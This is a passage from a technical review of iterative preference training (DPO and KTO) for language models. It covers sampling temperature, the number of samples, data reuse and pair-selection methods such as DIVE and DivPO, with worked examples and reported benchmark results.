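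The first-round result is good evidence that how well data work depends on more than their quality. It doesn't show that variety itself helps, because more varied responses probably also differ more in quality, which gives DPO a clearer contrast between the preferred and rejected responses.

To choose between the two sources, Sun and colleagues compare two fresh responses with two stored ones for each prompt. If PairRM scores the fresh ones higher in more than half the comparisons, their rule is to train on fresh data. (The paper's formula for the score has the two sides swapped, but its algorithm and results fit this description.) Fresh responses won 62% of the comparisons for Llama-3 at the start, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2.

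The rule was right about the better source in 14 of 15 cases, which covered each model at its starting point and after a first round on either fresh or stored data. The exception was Zephyr after a first round on fresh data. Fresh responses won 58% of the comparisons, but stored data added 8.5 points and fresh data only 5.5. In a separate comparison that corrected for length, fresh responses won only 46% of the time, so their length may have caused the error.

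These results favour fresh samples for a policy like Xiong and colleagues'. Nearly half of its first-round trajectories were already correct after its initial fine-tuning. But UltraFeedback responses differ much more from the policy's own than an earlier checkpoint's do, so we can infer little from the comparison about the 20-and-10 mixture. Sun and colleagues switched completely from one source to the other and left gradual blending to future work.

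The order of the data can also matter more with a different loss. With SLiC-HF, another method that learns from pairs, Llama-3 reached 28.9% after a round on stored data and then fell to 12.7% on fresh data. The same sequence had worked well with DPO.

### Improving only the winners

Developers can also keep the losers and replace the winners with better responses. Kim and colleagues did this with the model Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT. They sampled several responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and used the one that a reward model scored highest as the new winner. They then repeated the process with the trained model.

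The first improved model won 52.7% of comparisons against one trained on the original pairs. The second won 52.1% against the first and 58.6% against the model trained on the original pairs. The 58.6% also reflects an extra round of training, so better winning responses may not account for the whole gain. The training pairs contrasted model versions even more strongly than the maths mixture did, because every new winning response came from the policy's side and the losing responses stayed the same.

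Kim and colleagues justify the approach with their toy model, where choosing the best of $K$ samples strengthens the training signal if the policy is far from the correct answer. Part of this argument is weak because they calculate only an upper limit on the gradient. A higher limit does not guarantee a larger gradient. Their formula for the curvature of the loss is exact, and it shows that choosing the best of $K$ raises the curvature when the policy is far from the target but lowers it by at least a quarter when the policy is close. The benefit should therefore shrink in later rounds.

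### Reusing pairs from earlier rounds

Reusing old pairs requires no generation, but they contain less new information than fresh responses from an old checkpoint. A stored pair repeats a comparison the policy has already learned from. An old checkpoint can answer the current round's prompts, so its mistakes can be compared with the new policy's solutions.

Updating the reference model increases the effect of this repetition. It restores the starting gradient weight of pairs that the policy already separates well, so an old comparison gets as much weight as a new one. Developers who reuse pairs therefore have more reason to keep the reference fixed or to leave out pairs that are already well separated.

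Xiong and colleagues' algorithm adds each round's pairs to a growing dataset, and their theory assumes that the policy learns from all of it. In their experiments, they appear to have trained only on the new pairs, since they report 15,000 to 20,000 examples per round and at most one pass through them. DIVE, a method designed to keep responses varied, reuses the data from all its rounds.

Choosing which stored pairs to train on can help even without new samples. *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) trains a small scheduler that picks 32 of every 64 pairs to suit the model's current state. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO with this scheduler beat the best competing offline method by 0.4 to 6.3 points in length-corrected win rate, depending on the set-up. These runs used a fixed dataset, so they do not show whether the scheduler would help when fresh samples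 are available.

### Whether mixtures help KTO

The maths ablation covers only DPO, so any benefit for KTO is inferred. KTO needs wrong responses, and the mixture supplies more of them. On prompts where the current policy is right 97% of the time and the old one 90%, it supplies 1.6 wrong responses per prompt instead of 0.9. The bias between versions remains, because the old model writes a larger share of the undesirable responses than of the desirable ones. Pairing within a model can't remove this bias, since KTO doesn't use pairs, but developers could take equal numbers of right and wrong responses from each model.

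KTO might gain something that DPO would not from prompts where every response is right. When those responses come from the current policy, their average push at the start of a round is zero. For responses from an older policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big]=-\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\big)$$

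Raising the probability of these responses therefore moves the policy back towards the older one. If the older policy used a wider range of correct methods, this should restore some of that range, and these prompts have no wrong responses to counteract this. Xiong and colleagues' KTO runs left out such prompts, so they could not show this effect.

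## Setting the temperature and the number of samples

Developers must also decide how randomly the generating models sample and how many responses to draw for each prompt. Raising the sampling temperature takes no extra computation per token and makes options that the policy has suppressed more likely to appear, but it also adds errors. Drawing more samples leaves the policy's output distribution unchanged, but each sample takes more computation.

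### What temperature does to a probability

Sampling at temperature $\tau$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$p_i^{(\tau)}=\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

Suppose three possible tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. At $\tau=1.5$, raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$ gives 0.932, 0.186 and 0.074. Dividing these by their sum, 1.192, gives new probabilities of 0.78, 0.16 and 0.06.

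| Token | $\tau=0.7$ | $\tau=1$ | $\tau=1.5$ | $\tau=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Uncommon | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Rare | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) shows that sampling at $\tau=1/n$ is equivalent to drawing $n$ times, keeping the result only if all $n$ draws agree, and otherwise starting again. At $\tau=0.5$, both draws give the common token 81% of the time and the rare one only 0.04% of the time.

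If the rare token starts a different solution method, 30 samples include that method at least once 45% of the time at $\tau=1$ and 85% of the time at $\tau=1.5$. A token with a probability of one in a million at $\tau=1$ becomes about 80 times as likely at $\tau=1.5$, but 30 samples still miss it more than 99% of the time.

Raising the temperature further doesn't solve this, because the vocabulary also contains thousands of tokens that make no sense at that point. If 10,000 of them have a probability of $10^{-8}$ each, their combined probability starts at 0.01% and grows faster than that of the one-in-a-million token. The one-in-a-million token then can't exceed a probability of about 0.05% at any temperature.

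The same nonsensical tokens cause errors to build up over a long response. For the next table, we assume that the model chooses between one sensible token and these 10,000 at every step, and that choosing any of the 10,000 ruins the solution.

| Temperature | Chance of a bad token at each step | Chance that 300 tokens contain none |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.01% | 97% |
| 1.1 | 0.05% | 85% |
| 1.2 | 0.21% | 52% |
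| 1.3 | 0.70% | 12% |
| 1.5 | 4.4% | about 1 in 800,000 |

Real models can recover from some bad tokens, so the true decline is probably gentler. Many developers also sample only from the most likely tokens (top-k or top-p sampling), which removes nonsense along with any good option below the cut-off. Neither Xiong and colleagues nor Dong and colleagues used a cut-off. A cut-off would not remove every error. Chang, Reitter and colleagues (2023) warn in *KL-Divergence Guided Temperature Sampling* that higher temperatures also produce tokens that are sensible but not factual.

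The temperature formula is applied to one token at a time, not to whole responses. *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, by Shih, Sadigh and Ermon, calls the usual method myopic for this reason. Suppose that 60% of responses have an opening that leads to a single solution, and 40% have one that leads to ten equally likely solutions. At $\tau=1.5$, token-by-token sampling produces the second opening 43% of the time, whereas applying the formula to the eleven complete solutions would produce it 62% of the time. Calculations that treat each response as one option are therefore only a rough guide to temperature.

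### One temperature for every response

Too low a temperature gives DPO nearly identical responses to compare, while too high a temperature produces rejected responses that the policy would rarely write. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) tested this trade-off in three rounds of iterative DPO on chat with Mistral-7B-it and Gemma2-2b-it. Lowering the temperature improved the final model until the responses to a prompt became too similar to tell apart, and then performance fell. The turning point was around 1.0 for Mistral and 0.9 for Gemma. The scores come from AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, so they don't show how temperature affects mathematical accuracy.

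The same paper reports a small test in which Mathstral-7b-it, a mathematics model, was trained on GSM8K for three rounds, with only the source of the losing responses varied. Wrong answers sampled at temperature 0.7 produced a more accurate final model than wrong answers sampled at 1.0, and both did better than responses to other problems. The paper calls the low-temperature mistakes harder negatives. The policy makes these errors even when it stays close to its most likely tokens, so correcting them should improve ordinary accuracy more than correcting errors that occur only when sampling is more random. But the comparison covers just two temperatures, and the paper presents the accuracies in a chart, with no repeated runs to show how much they vary.

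The best temperature also depends on the number of samples. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* found that for Mistral-7B-it and Mathstral-7b-it on GSM8K and MATH, a low temperature gave the highest pass@1, while a higher temperature gave better pass@$N$ once $N$ was above about 10. A higher temperature can make more samples fail, but it also improves the chance of finding an unusual solution, which helps more when there are many samples.

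Pass@$N$ measures only whether sampling finds a right answer, but a preference loss also needs suitable wrong answers. The paper's main chat runs compared several ranking losses and drew ten responses per prompt. For these runs, the paper searched temperatures from 0.8 to 1.2 and chose 0.8 for the Mistral instruct model, which is below the range that worked in its DPO temperature test. The lower temperature may have sufficed because the best and worst of ten responses can still differ clearly when most are alike.

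*InCo-DPO* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for DPO on responses whose first few tokens come from a stronger model. Temperature barely changed the average reward. At low temperatures, the winner's and loser's rewards were too close, so the model underfitted, while high temperatures produced more tokens that were unlikely under the current policy. Raising the temperature therefore weakens the protection that on-policy sampling offers against the squeezing effect. In the three-token example, the average log-probability of a sampled token under the policy falls from −0.38 at $\tau=1$ to −0.72 at $\tau=1.5$.

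A higher temperature also changes which correct responses become winners. If one correct response is three times as likely as another at $\tau=1$, it supplies about 83% of the winners at $\tau=0.7$, 75% at 1 and about 68% at 1.5. Raising the temperature should therefore slow the rate at which the more common solution replaces the other, although none of these papers measures that effect over rounds.

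With KTO, the sampling temperature also matters for prompts whose responses are all correct. At $\tau=1$, the average update from these responses starts at zero. At a higher temperature, the update flattens the policy, which could restore some variety, and at a lower temperature it sharpens the policy further. These effects follow from the loss, but none of these experiments varied the temperature for iterative KTO.

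### Two temperatures for each prompt

In May 2024, Dong and colleagues recommended sampling at more than one temperature. Their theory, like that of Xiong and colleagues, calls for a second policy that explores responses of uncertain quality, but theirs also requires this policy to stay close to the main one. No formula gives the uncertainty outside a simple linear case, so the paper instead suggests three variants of the current model: checkpoints from different points in training, as Anthropic used for Claude; different sampling temperatures, as Meta used for Llama 2; and the best of $n$ responses, as ranked by a reward model. The KL divergence between the best-of-$n$ policy and the original is at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or 1.2 for $n=8$, so best-of-$n$ sampling stays fairly close to the original policy.

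They combined the second and third options. In every round, they drew half of the responses to each prompt at temperature 1.0 and half at 0.7, scored them all with a reward model, and paired the best with the worst. They discarded pairs whose two responses were the same. The paper gives $n$ as 8 in one place and describes 16 responses per prompt in another.

They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, then trained it for three rounds with $\beta=0.1$. Each round used 20,000 new prompts plus all the pairs from earlier rounds. They kept the fine-tuned model as the reference throughout but started each round from the latest policy. This halved the training time compared with restarting from the fine-tuned model, with no visible loss in performance.

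| Training | AlpacaEval 2 (length-corrected) | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 10.2 | 5.6 | 74.2 |
| Offline DPO | 22.5 | 22.4 | 79.8 |
| Iterative DPO | 31.3 | 29.1 | 80.7 |

Iterative training clearly helped on chat, but the recommendation to sample at two temperatures is not backed by an ablation. No run used a single temperature, so the results do not show whether mixing 1.0 and 0.7 helped.

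Best-against-worst selection also magnifies the reward model's biases. The final model wrote long answers, averaging 656 words or tokens (the paper does not state the unit) on Arena-Hard prompts. Subtracting a small length penalty from each reward cut the average to 382 and raised the AlpacaEval 2 score to 38.1, but lowered the Arena-Hard and GSM8K scores to 22.1 and 78.8.

Sampling at two temperatures can introduce the same kind of bias as sampling from two models. Suppose a policy is right 95% of the time at temperature 0.7 and 90% of the time at 1.0, and developers draw 15 responses at each. About two thirds of the wrong responses then come from the higher temperature, while the right responses are split almost evenly. With random pairing, 34% of pairs have a winner from 0.7 and a loser from 1.0, and 16% have the reverse.

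Pairs with winners drawn at 0.7 and losers drawn at 1.0 partly teach the policy to imitate low-temperature sampling. Leaving correctness aside, the losers have no net effect on the policy on average at the start of a round. The winners pull it towards the sharper distribution they came from, just as responses from an older policy pull it back towards that policy. Mixing temperatures to make the data more varied can therefore make the model's outputs less varied. Developers can avoid this by pairing responses from the same temperature, though they will lose a few prompts whose only mistakes came from one setting.

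*LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* describes a comparison that could have helped settle the matter, between drawing two responses at temperature 1.0 and drawing two at 1.0 and two at 0.5, then ranking all four. The results table for that experiment does not include the comparison. The second version would also have had twice as many responses to choose from, so any difference might not have been due to temperature alone.

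### Raising the temperature over the rounds

Because training sharpens the policy, a temperature that suits the first round may be too low for the third. Meta reported a similar effect in *Llama 2* (2023), where the best temperature changed as the model did. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, a temperature of 1.2 to 1.3 gave the highest reward when the team drew between 10 and 100 responses and kept the best. This result measures the quality of the best response, not the accuracy of a model trained on the samples, and it doesn't cover the losing responses that DPO needs.

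The most detailed test of a changing temperature comes from Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *B-STaR*. They trained Mistral-7B on MATH problems for nine rounds by fine-tuning it on its own correct responses, so the method is neither DPO nor KTO. Before each round, they tried temperatures from 0.5 to 1.2 on 600 training problems and chose the one with the highest average "balance score":

$$\min\Big(\frac{n'}{n^*},1\Big)\cdot\frac{n'}{n}$$

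For each problem, $n$ is the number of responses that pass a filter, and $n'$ is the number of different correct responses among them. The target $n^*$ is 6 in this setup. Four different correct responses with no wrong ones would score 0.67, as would eight different correct responses out of twelve.

The search set the temperature to 0.5 for the first round and raised it to 1.1 by the fifth, where it mostly stayed. Zeng and colleagues explain that a weak model needs a low temperature to produce correct solutions at all, whereas a stronger one needs a higher temperature to keep its solutions varied. Their method filtered solutions by a threshold on a reward that combined the final answer with a score for the reasoning steps, and they adjusted this threshold in the same way. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

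| Settings | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed temperature of 1.0, fixed threshold | 46.8 | 23.2 |
| Temperature adjusted each round | 53.1 | 25.0 |
| Threshold adjusted each round | 49.1 | 24.6 |
| Both adjusted | 53.8 | 27.8 |
| Fixed temperature of 1.1, later threshold throughout | 40.4 | 18.2 |

Adjusting the temperature alone added 6.3 points on GSM8K, about three standard errors. The 1.8-point gain on MATH could easily be due to chance, since the test had only 500 problems. In the last row, the settings chosen for later rounds did badly when used from the start, but they change the threshold as well as the temperature.

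The exact temperature schedule probably matters little. Repeating the search in finer steps changed the final balance score only from 0.679 to 0.684, although the chosen temperature moved up and down between 0.85 and 1.15 after the second round.

This rule needs changing for DPO because the balance score rewards only correct responses. A policy that gives six different correct answers and no wrong ones gets a perfect score but supplies no usable pair. DPO developers could test a few temperatures on several hundred prompts and compare the share of prompts that yield a usable pair, while checking that the wrong responses contain plausible mistakes rather than gibberish. No experiment covered here has tested this approach.

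Other methods also adjust the temperature automatically. *Generalists vs. Specialists* (2024), which trains language models in rounds to design biological sequences, normally samples at six temperatures between 0.6 and 1.6. If the previous round's sequences differed from one another at fewer than 7.5% of positions on average, it adds 0.6 to all six temperatures. It reports no ablation of this rule. *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* argues that fixed temperatures and simple schedules cannot adapt to the changing needs of training, so it learns a distribution over temperatures alongside the policy. It uses online reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO, so its results may not carry over to preference optimisation in long rounds.

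### How many samples to draw

Xiong and colleagues kept the temperature at 1.0 and varied the number of responses per prompt, $N$, over three rounds of DPO on Gemma-1.1-it-7B. All three runs used mixture sampling.

| Responses per prompt | Prompts covered in round 1 | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model before DPO) | – | 77.5 | 46.1 |
| 6 | 60% | 82.0 | 49.2 |
| 12 | 83.0% | 83.5 | 51.2 |
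| 30 | 92.5% | 83.9 | 51.2 |

Going from 6 to 12 responses added 1.5 points on GSM8K (about one standard error) and 2.0 on MATH (about two). Going from 12 to 30 added 0.4 points on GSM8K and nothing on MATH. Six responses gave more than two thirds of the GSM8K gain and three fifths of the MATH gain.

One reason for the flattening is that the easily covered prompts come first. With 20,000 prompts in a round, going from 6 to 12 responses per prompt covers about 4,600 more prompts and requires 26 extra responses for each one gained. Going from 12 to 30 covers only 1,900 more and requires about 190 extra responses for each. Since the best checkpoints appeared after 4,800 to 19,200 examples, the run with six responses may already have had enough pairs for most of a round.

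The added prompts are also less reliable. Suppose a policy cannot solve a problem but reaches the right number by faulty reasoning 3% of the time. The chance of at least one such answer is 17% with six samples and 60% with 30. Every winner for that problem then trains the policy on faulty reasoning.

Xiong and colleagues drew one winner and one loser at random for each prompt, so extra samples have almost no effect on prompts that already have a pair. More samples could help if developers selected the pair for variety instead.

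When a reward model picks the best and worst responses, increasing $N$ widens the reward gap between them, but by less and less. If rewards are normally distributed, the average gap is 1.1 standard deviations with 2 responses, 2.8 with 8 and 3.5 with 16. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* increased $N$ from 4 to 10 in steps of two, treating the best response as the winner and the rest as losers. Chat scores rose with each step, but by a smaller amount each time.

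### Paying for samples or raising the temperature

The compute needed for generation grows in proportion to $N$. At 30 responses of up to 2,048 tokens for each of 20,000 prompts, a round generates up to 1.2 billion tokens. Training on 20,000 pairs processes at most 82 million tokens, although each takes more compute. Xiong and colleagues used eight A100 GPUs for training and another eight for generation and evaluation, and reported that the main experiment took 24 to 48 hours. Cutting $N$ from 30 to 12 removes 60% of the generation and, in their results, barely lowers accuracy.

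On prompts the policy has nearly mastered, raising the temperature can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to find a wrong answer. In the example with four responses, wrong answers make up about 2% of the probability after three ideal rounds, so 30 samples have a 47% chance of including at least one. If we treat each response as a single option, sampling at $\tau=1.5$ raises the wrong share to 7% and that chance to 89%. Reaching 89% at $\tau=1$ would take about 105 samples.

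On hard prompts, the same change makes right answers rarer. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time at $\tau=1$ with a 300-token solution, and a temperature of 1.2 adds errors at the rate in the earlier table, the success rate falls to 2.7%. Developers would then need 56 samples to have the same chance of at least one right answer as with 30 samples at $\tau=1$, unless the extra randomness also uncovered new solutions.

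Developers can therefore reduce the number of responses most by drawing them in stages. They could draw 6 responses to every prompt, 6 more for prompts that still have no pair, and another 18 for those still without one. If "covered" means that a prompt has a pair, the first-round figures imply that this would take an average of 11.5 responses per prompt to reach the same coverage as drawing 30 for every prompt. In the later stages, a temperature somewhat above 1 suits prompts whose responses are all correct, while prompts whose responses are all wrong should stay at 1.0 or lower. This estimated reduction is calculated from the published coverage, and none of these experiments trained a model this way.

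## Selecting varied pairs and changing the loss

After generating a round's responses, developers can still choose which ones to train on and change how the loss uses them. In the main run by Xiong and colleagues, each prompt had 30 responses, but training used only two, drawn at random. Selecting for variety instead could make the training data more diverse without generating more responses, though it cannot add a solution that none of the responses contain. Unlike raising the temperature, it also keeps the training data close to what the policy normally writes.

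The table lists three ways to select pairs and two additions to the loss. All the experiments used DPO or a closely related method, and none used KTO.

| Change | Variety measured | Accuracy measured | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied pairs from all rounds so far | Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Rare good responses against common poor ones | Yes | No, only validity and a reward model's scores | 1 stage, offline or online |
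| A limit on how often a response appears | No | Yes | 3 |
| A term that raises the winner's likelihood | No, only log-probabilities | Yes | 1 to 4 |
| A bonus for exploration | Yes, in wording | Yes | 3 in the chat runs |

### Varied pairs from a larger pool

Qin, Liu and Liu (2025), in *DIVE*, changed both the pool of responses and the choice of pairs. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the training problems of GSM8K or MATH, then ran up to six rounds of DPO with $\beta=0.4$, updating the reference model each time. Their method adds four steps to each round:

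1. Sample 50 responses to each problem instead of 10.
2. Add the responses from all earlier rounds to the pool.
3. Turn each response into a vector with an embedding model and discard extreme outliers.
4. Pick one response at random, then repeatedly add whichever response makes the selected set most varied, stopping at five.

The selection covers both correct and incorrect responses and gives at most five pairs per problem. Step 3 exists because choosing only for variety reduced accuracy, which Qin and colleagues attributed to odd, low-quality responses.

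The next table compares ordinary iterative training with the new steps. Wording is measured by the share of distinct n-grams and meaning by embedding distance, both for correct responses only. The last column for each benchmark gives pass@1, then pass@50, in per cent.

| Method | Samples | GSM8K wording | GSM8K meaning | GSM8K accuracy | MATH wording | MATH meaning | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
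| Ordinary | 10 | 0.345 | 0.111 | 70.4 / 97.6 | 0.647 | 0.247 | 17.6 / 58.0 |
| Ordinary | 50 | 0.309 | 0.106 | 71.8 / 97.5 | 0.612 | 0.228 | 18.6 / 60.6 |
| Earlier rounds added | 50 | 0.348 | 0.118 | 71.6 / 97.4 | 0.635 | 0.247 | 19.0 / 60.6 |
| Varied selection | 50 | 0.440 | 0.145 | 71.6 / 97.6 | 0.694 | 0.264 | 18.8 / 59.4 |
| Both | 50 | 0.448 | 0.152 | 72.2 / 97.2 | 0.692 | 0.273 | 19.4 / 58.6 |

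Most of the gain in variety came from selection. With 50 samples, the full method raised the two GSM8K variety scores by 45% and 43%, and the MATH scores by 13% and 20%. Drawing more samples without selecting among them lowered variety. Part of that drop may be due to extra training. The runs with 50 samples probably trained on more pairs, because ten samples often contain fewer than five wrong answers.

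Selection has such a large effect because it can make a rare method much more common among the winners than among the correct samples. Suppose a policy solves a problem 70% of the time, and 2% of its correct solutions use an unusual method. Fifty samples then contain about 35 correct solutions, and at least one uses the unusual method about half the time. If the selection step picks one such solution as one of five winners whenever the method appears, the method supplies 10% of the winners on average, five times its share of the correct samples. A faulty solution that reaches the right number by luck would get the same boost, unless its text is strange enough for the outlier filter to catch.

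The table's two variety measures favour the method because it used them to choose responses. However, variety also rose when measured with two stronger embedding models and by counting distinct equation sequences on GSM8K. That count comes closer to measuring different solution methods.

The accuracy gains are too small to distinguish from chance. On GSM8K, the full method led ordinary training by 0.4 points with 50 samples, but the standard error of the difference is about 1.7 points. Every MATH accuracy is a multiple of 0.2 points, which suggests the test had 500 problems. If so, the standard error of a difference is about 2.5 points for pass@1 and 3.1 for pass@50, larger than any gap between the 50-sample runs. Each row also comes from that method's best round, so different rows may come from different rounds.

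Qin and colleagues therefore show that a policy can keep more variety with no visible loss of accuracy, but not that the extra variety makes later rounds more productive. If lost variety had been holding accuracy back by several points, six rounds on GSM8K should have been enough to reveal the effect.

They also compared two runs that used varied selection and enlarged the pool from 10 to 60 responses per problem over six rounds. One run kept the responses from earlier rounds, and the other sampled the whole pool afresh each round. Keeping old responses preserved more variety and took 60 samples per problem in total instead of 210. This agrees with the earlier argument that a policy cannot resample what it has lost. But the learning rate was $3\times10^{-8}$, about one seventh of the rate that Xiong and colleagues used for a Mistral model of the same size. With larger steps, old responses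 would become unlikely under the policy sooner and might do more harm.

Correct responses lost the most variety on easy problems. Over the rounds, their variety fell by 43.8% on problems the model solved at least 80% of the time, and by 19.7% on those it solved less than 20% of the time. Selecting varied pairs helped at every level of difficulty. Developers who can do this for only some prompts should probably start with the easy ones, as long as the model still gives a wrong answer to pair with a correct one.

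### Rare good responses against common poor ones

Choosing a varied set treats winners and losers alike. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead introduces DivPO, which pairs an unusual good response with a typical bad one.

DivPO first scores all the responses to a prompt with a reward model. Responses within $\rho$ of the top score count as good and those within $\rho$ of the bottom score count as bad, where $\rho$ is a percentage of the range of scores. If the scores run from 0 to 10 and $\rho$ is 30%, responses scoring 7 or more are good and those scoring 3 or less are bad. DivPO takes the most unusual good response as the winner and the least unusual bad response as the loser, then applies the ordinary DPO loss. At $\rho=0$, it pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one.

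The paper tests three ways to decide what counts as unusual: low probability under the model, rare words, and a judge model's assessment.

The four-response example shows how the rule behaves over several rounds. A and B are right, C and D are wrong, and a rarer response is one with lower probability. Suppose again that training can adjust each logit independently and that a round ends when the log-ratios of winner and loser differ by 2. The first round pairs B with C, because B is the rarer right response and C is the more common wrong one.

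| Rounds completed | A (right) | B (right) | C (wrong) | D (wrong) | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 0.288 | 0.587 | 0.053 | 0.072 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.540 | 0.405 | 0.037 | 0.018 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.323 | 0.658 | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.5 |

With random pairs, A's lead over B grew to 7 to 1 in three rounds. Under this rule, the less probable right response becomes the next winner, so neither disappears. After two rounds, the probabilities are the same as after two ideal updates. The correction depends on recomputing rarity with the current policy, because a single long round on fixed pairs would keep raising B's probability. Wrong responses still become scarce as quickly as before, so the rule doesn't slow the loss of usable pairs.

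Common losers also cause less of the squeezing effect than rare ones, and DIVE's varied losers include more of the rare kind.

Lanchantin and colleagues tested DivPO on two creative tasks with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the first, the model invented a person's first name, city of birth and occupation in a fixed data format. The variety score is the number of distinct entries divided by the number of valid outputs, averaged over the three fields. The figures below come from 10,000 outputs per model, and the DivPO rows use word rarity as the diversity criterion.

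| Training | Variety | Valid outputs | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| Offline DPO | 20.4% | 99.3% | 0.142 |
| Offline DivPO | 45.0% | 98.7% | 0.139 |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 100.0% | 0.139 |
| Online DivPO | 54.1% | 99.8% | 0.141 |

Online DivPO produced more than six times as much variety as online DPO at about the same quality. The abstract's 45.6% improvement is this gap in percentage points. The comparison with the untrained model is less reliable, because fewer than half of its outputs were valid and a smaller set contains fewer repeats. Raising the untrained model's temperature did not help, because quality dropped sharply.

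All valid outputs earned the same reward in this task, so DivPO drew both winners and losers from the valid outputs and trained the model to prefer rare ones to common ones. Extra pairs of valid and invalid outputs protected quality. In mathematics, the same approach would penalise a correct solution for being common, which could lower accuracy if the common solution is also the most reliable.

In the second task, the model listed five words for a story with a given title. With $\rho$ at 30% and low probability as the criterion, DivPO's lists were 74.6% more varied than DPO's, and the reward model scored them 6.4% lower. The paper also tested DPO with different values of $\beta$ and the untrained model at different temperatures. At any given level of quality, DivPO's lists were at least as varied as those from either. This is the most direct evidence here that selecting pairs can work better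 than adjusting the temperature, although the temperature tested was the one used to generate final outputs, not training data.

The gains were smaller when the untrained model expanded these word lists into paragraph-long stories. At $\rho=30\%$, sets of 16 stories contained 15% more distinct words than sets expanded from DPO's lists, and their reward was 2.3% lower.

These results do not show how DivPO would affect mathematical accuracy over repeated rounds. With a right-or-wrong check, every correct response falls into the good group, so DivPO would choose the preferred response by rarity alone. Measuring rarity by total log-probability would favour long solutions, because total log-probability falls as a response gets longer. Dividing by length avoids that bias but may reward awkward wording. A label for the solution method would be a safer criterion, if developers can obtain one.

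### A limit on repeated responses

A simpler precaution is to cap how often one response can appear in the training pairs. Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, did this for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct, a model that answers questions about images. They sampled 32 responses to each prompt, and a judge model scored them against a checklist written for that prompt. They kept the four valid pairs with the widest score gaps, but let no response appear more than twice.

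The limit means that four pairs must include at least two different winners and two different losers. Without it, the best response could win all four. The full method ran in three rounds with an updated reference and averaged 61.01 on the team's own benchmark. Removing the limit reduced the average to 59.34, slightly below the untrained model's 59.48. The score on reasoning questions fell most, from 51.62 to 49.00.

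Removing the limit can only widen the score gaps of the chosen pairs. In a separate comparison, wide gaps worked slightly better than random ones, so the gaps are unlikely to explain the drop in performance. Repetition is a plausible cause, but Yu and colleagues did not measure variety, and the benchmark is not public. The table gives only one score per setting, with no estimate of variation between training runs.

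How the team judged quality mattered more than the limit. In a smaller experiment on diagrams, charts and science questions, training on pairs labelled only by final answer lowered average accuracy from 81.14% to 75.82%, while training on pairs chosen with the checklists raised it to 82.69%. A response can reach the correct final answer through poor reasoning, and making the pairs more varied doesn't fix that.

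Xiong and colleagues drew one pair per prompt, so their runs stayed within such a limit automatically. The limit matters for developers who take several pairs from each prompt, especially when correct or incorrect responses are scarce.

### A term that raises the winner's likelihood

DPO can lower the probability of the winners as well as the losers. An obvious remedy is to add ordinary imitation of the winner to the loss:

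$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{|y_w|}$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the winning response, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the added term, called the negative log-likelihood (NLL) loss. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan et al., 2024) used this version of the formula with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$.

The added term gains influence during a round. For a winner of 200 tokens, DPO initially raises the log-probability with a weight of 0.05, and the added term adds 0.005. DPO's weight falls as the policy separates the pair, while the added term's weight stays constant. The two are equal when the log-ratios of winner and loser differ by about 29. After that, training mostly imitates the sampled winners, including any imbalance between correct methods.

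Pang and colleagues trained Llama-2-70B-chat on about 7,500 GSM8K problems, reusing them in every round and updating the reference model each time. For each problem, they sampled 30 solutions and formed ten pairs. They used a temperature of 0.8 in the first two rounds and 1.3 in the next two, hoping to still get enough wrong answers. Accuracy rose from 55.6% to 73.1%, 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% over the four rounds.

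Without the added term, the first round reached only 61.8%, 11.3 points lower than with it. That gap is about six standard errors, so the choice of test problems cannot explain it. The log-probability of the winners fell during ordinary DPO and rose with the term.

Xiong and colleagues got the opposite result from a model they had already fine-tuned thoroughly. They then repeated the test on a model fine-tuned for only 100 steps, enough for it to learn to use Python.

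| Starting model and training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned for three epochs | 77.5 | 46.1 |
| Then three rounds of DPO | 83.9 | 51.2 |
| Then DPO with the likelihood term | 81.7 | 49.5 |
| Fine-tuned for 100 steps | 50.8 | 23.7 |
| Then one round of DPO | 57.8 | 27.9 |
| Then one round with the likelihood term | 61.0 | 30.1 |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that the term helps when the starting model is substantially undertrained. The differences are between 1.5 and 2.4 standard errors, and both benchmarks agree within each comparison. But the undertrained model had only one round of training, while the well-trained one had three and was at its best after the second. If 81.7% and 49.5% are the scores of that best model, it trailed ordinary DPO after two rounds by only 0.8 and 0.2 points, and the gap grew because the third round added nothing. The term might therefore help early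 rounds and hurt late ones, whatever the starting model.

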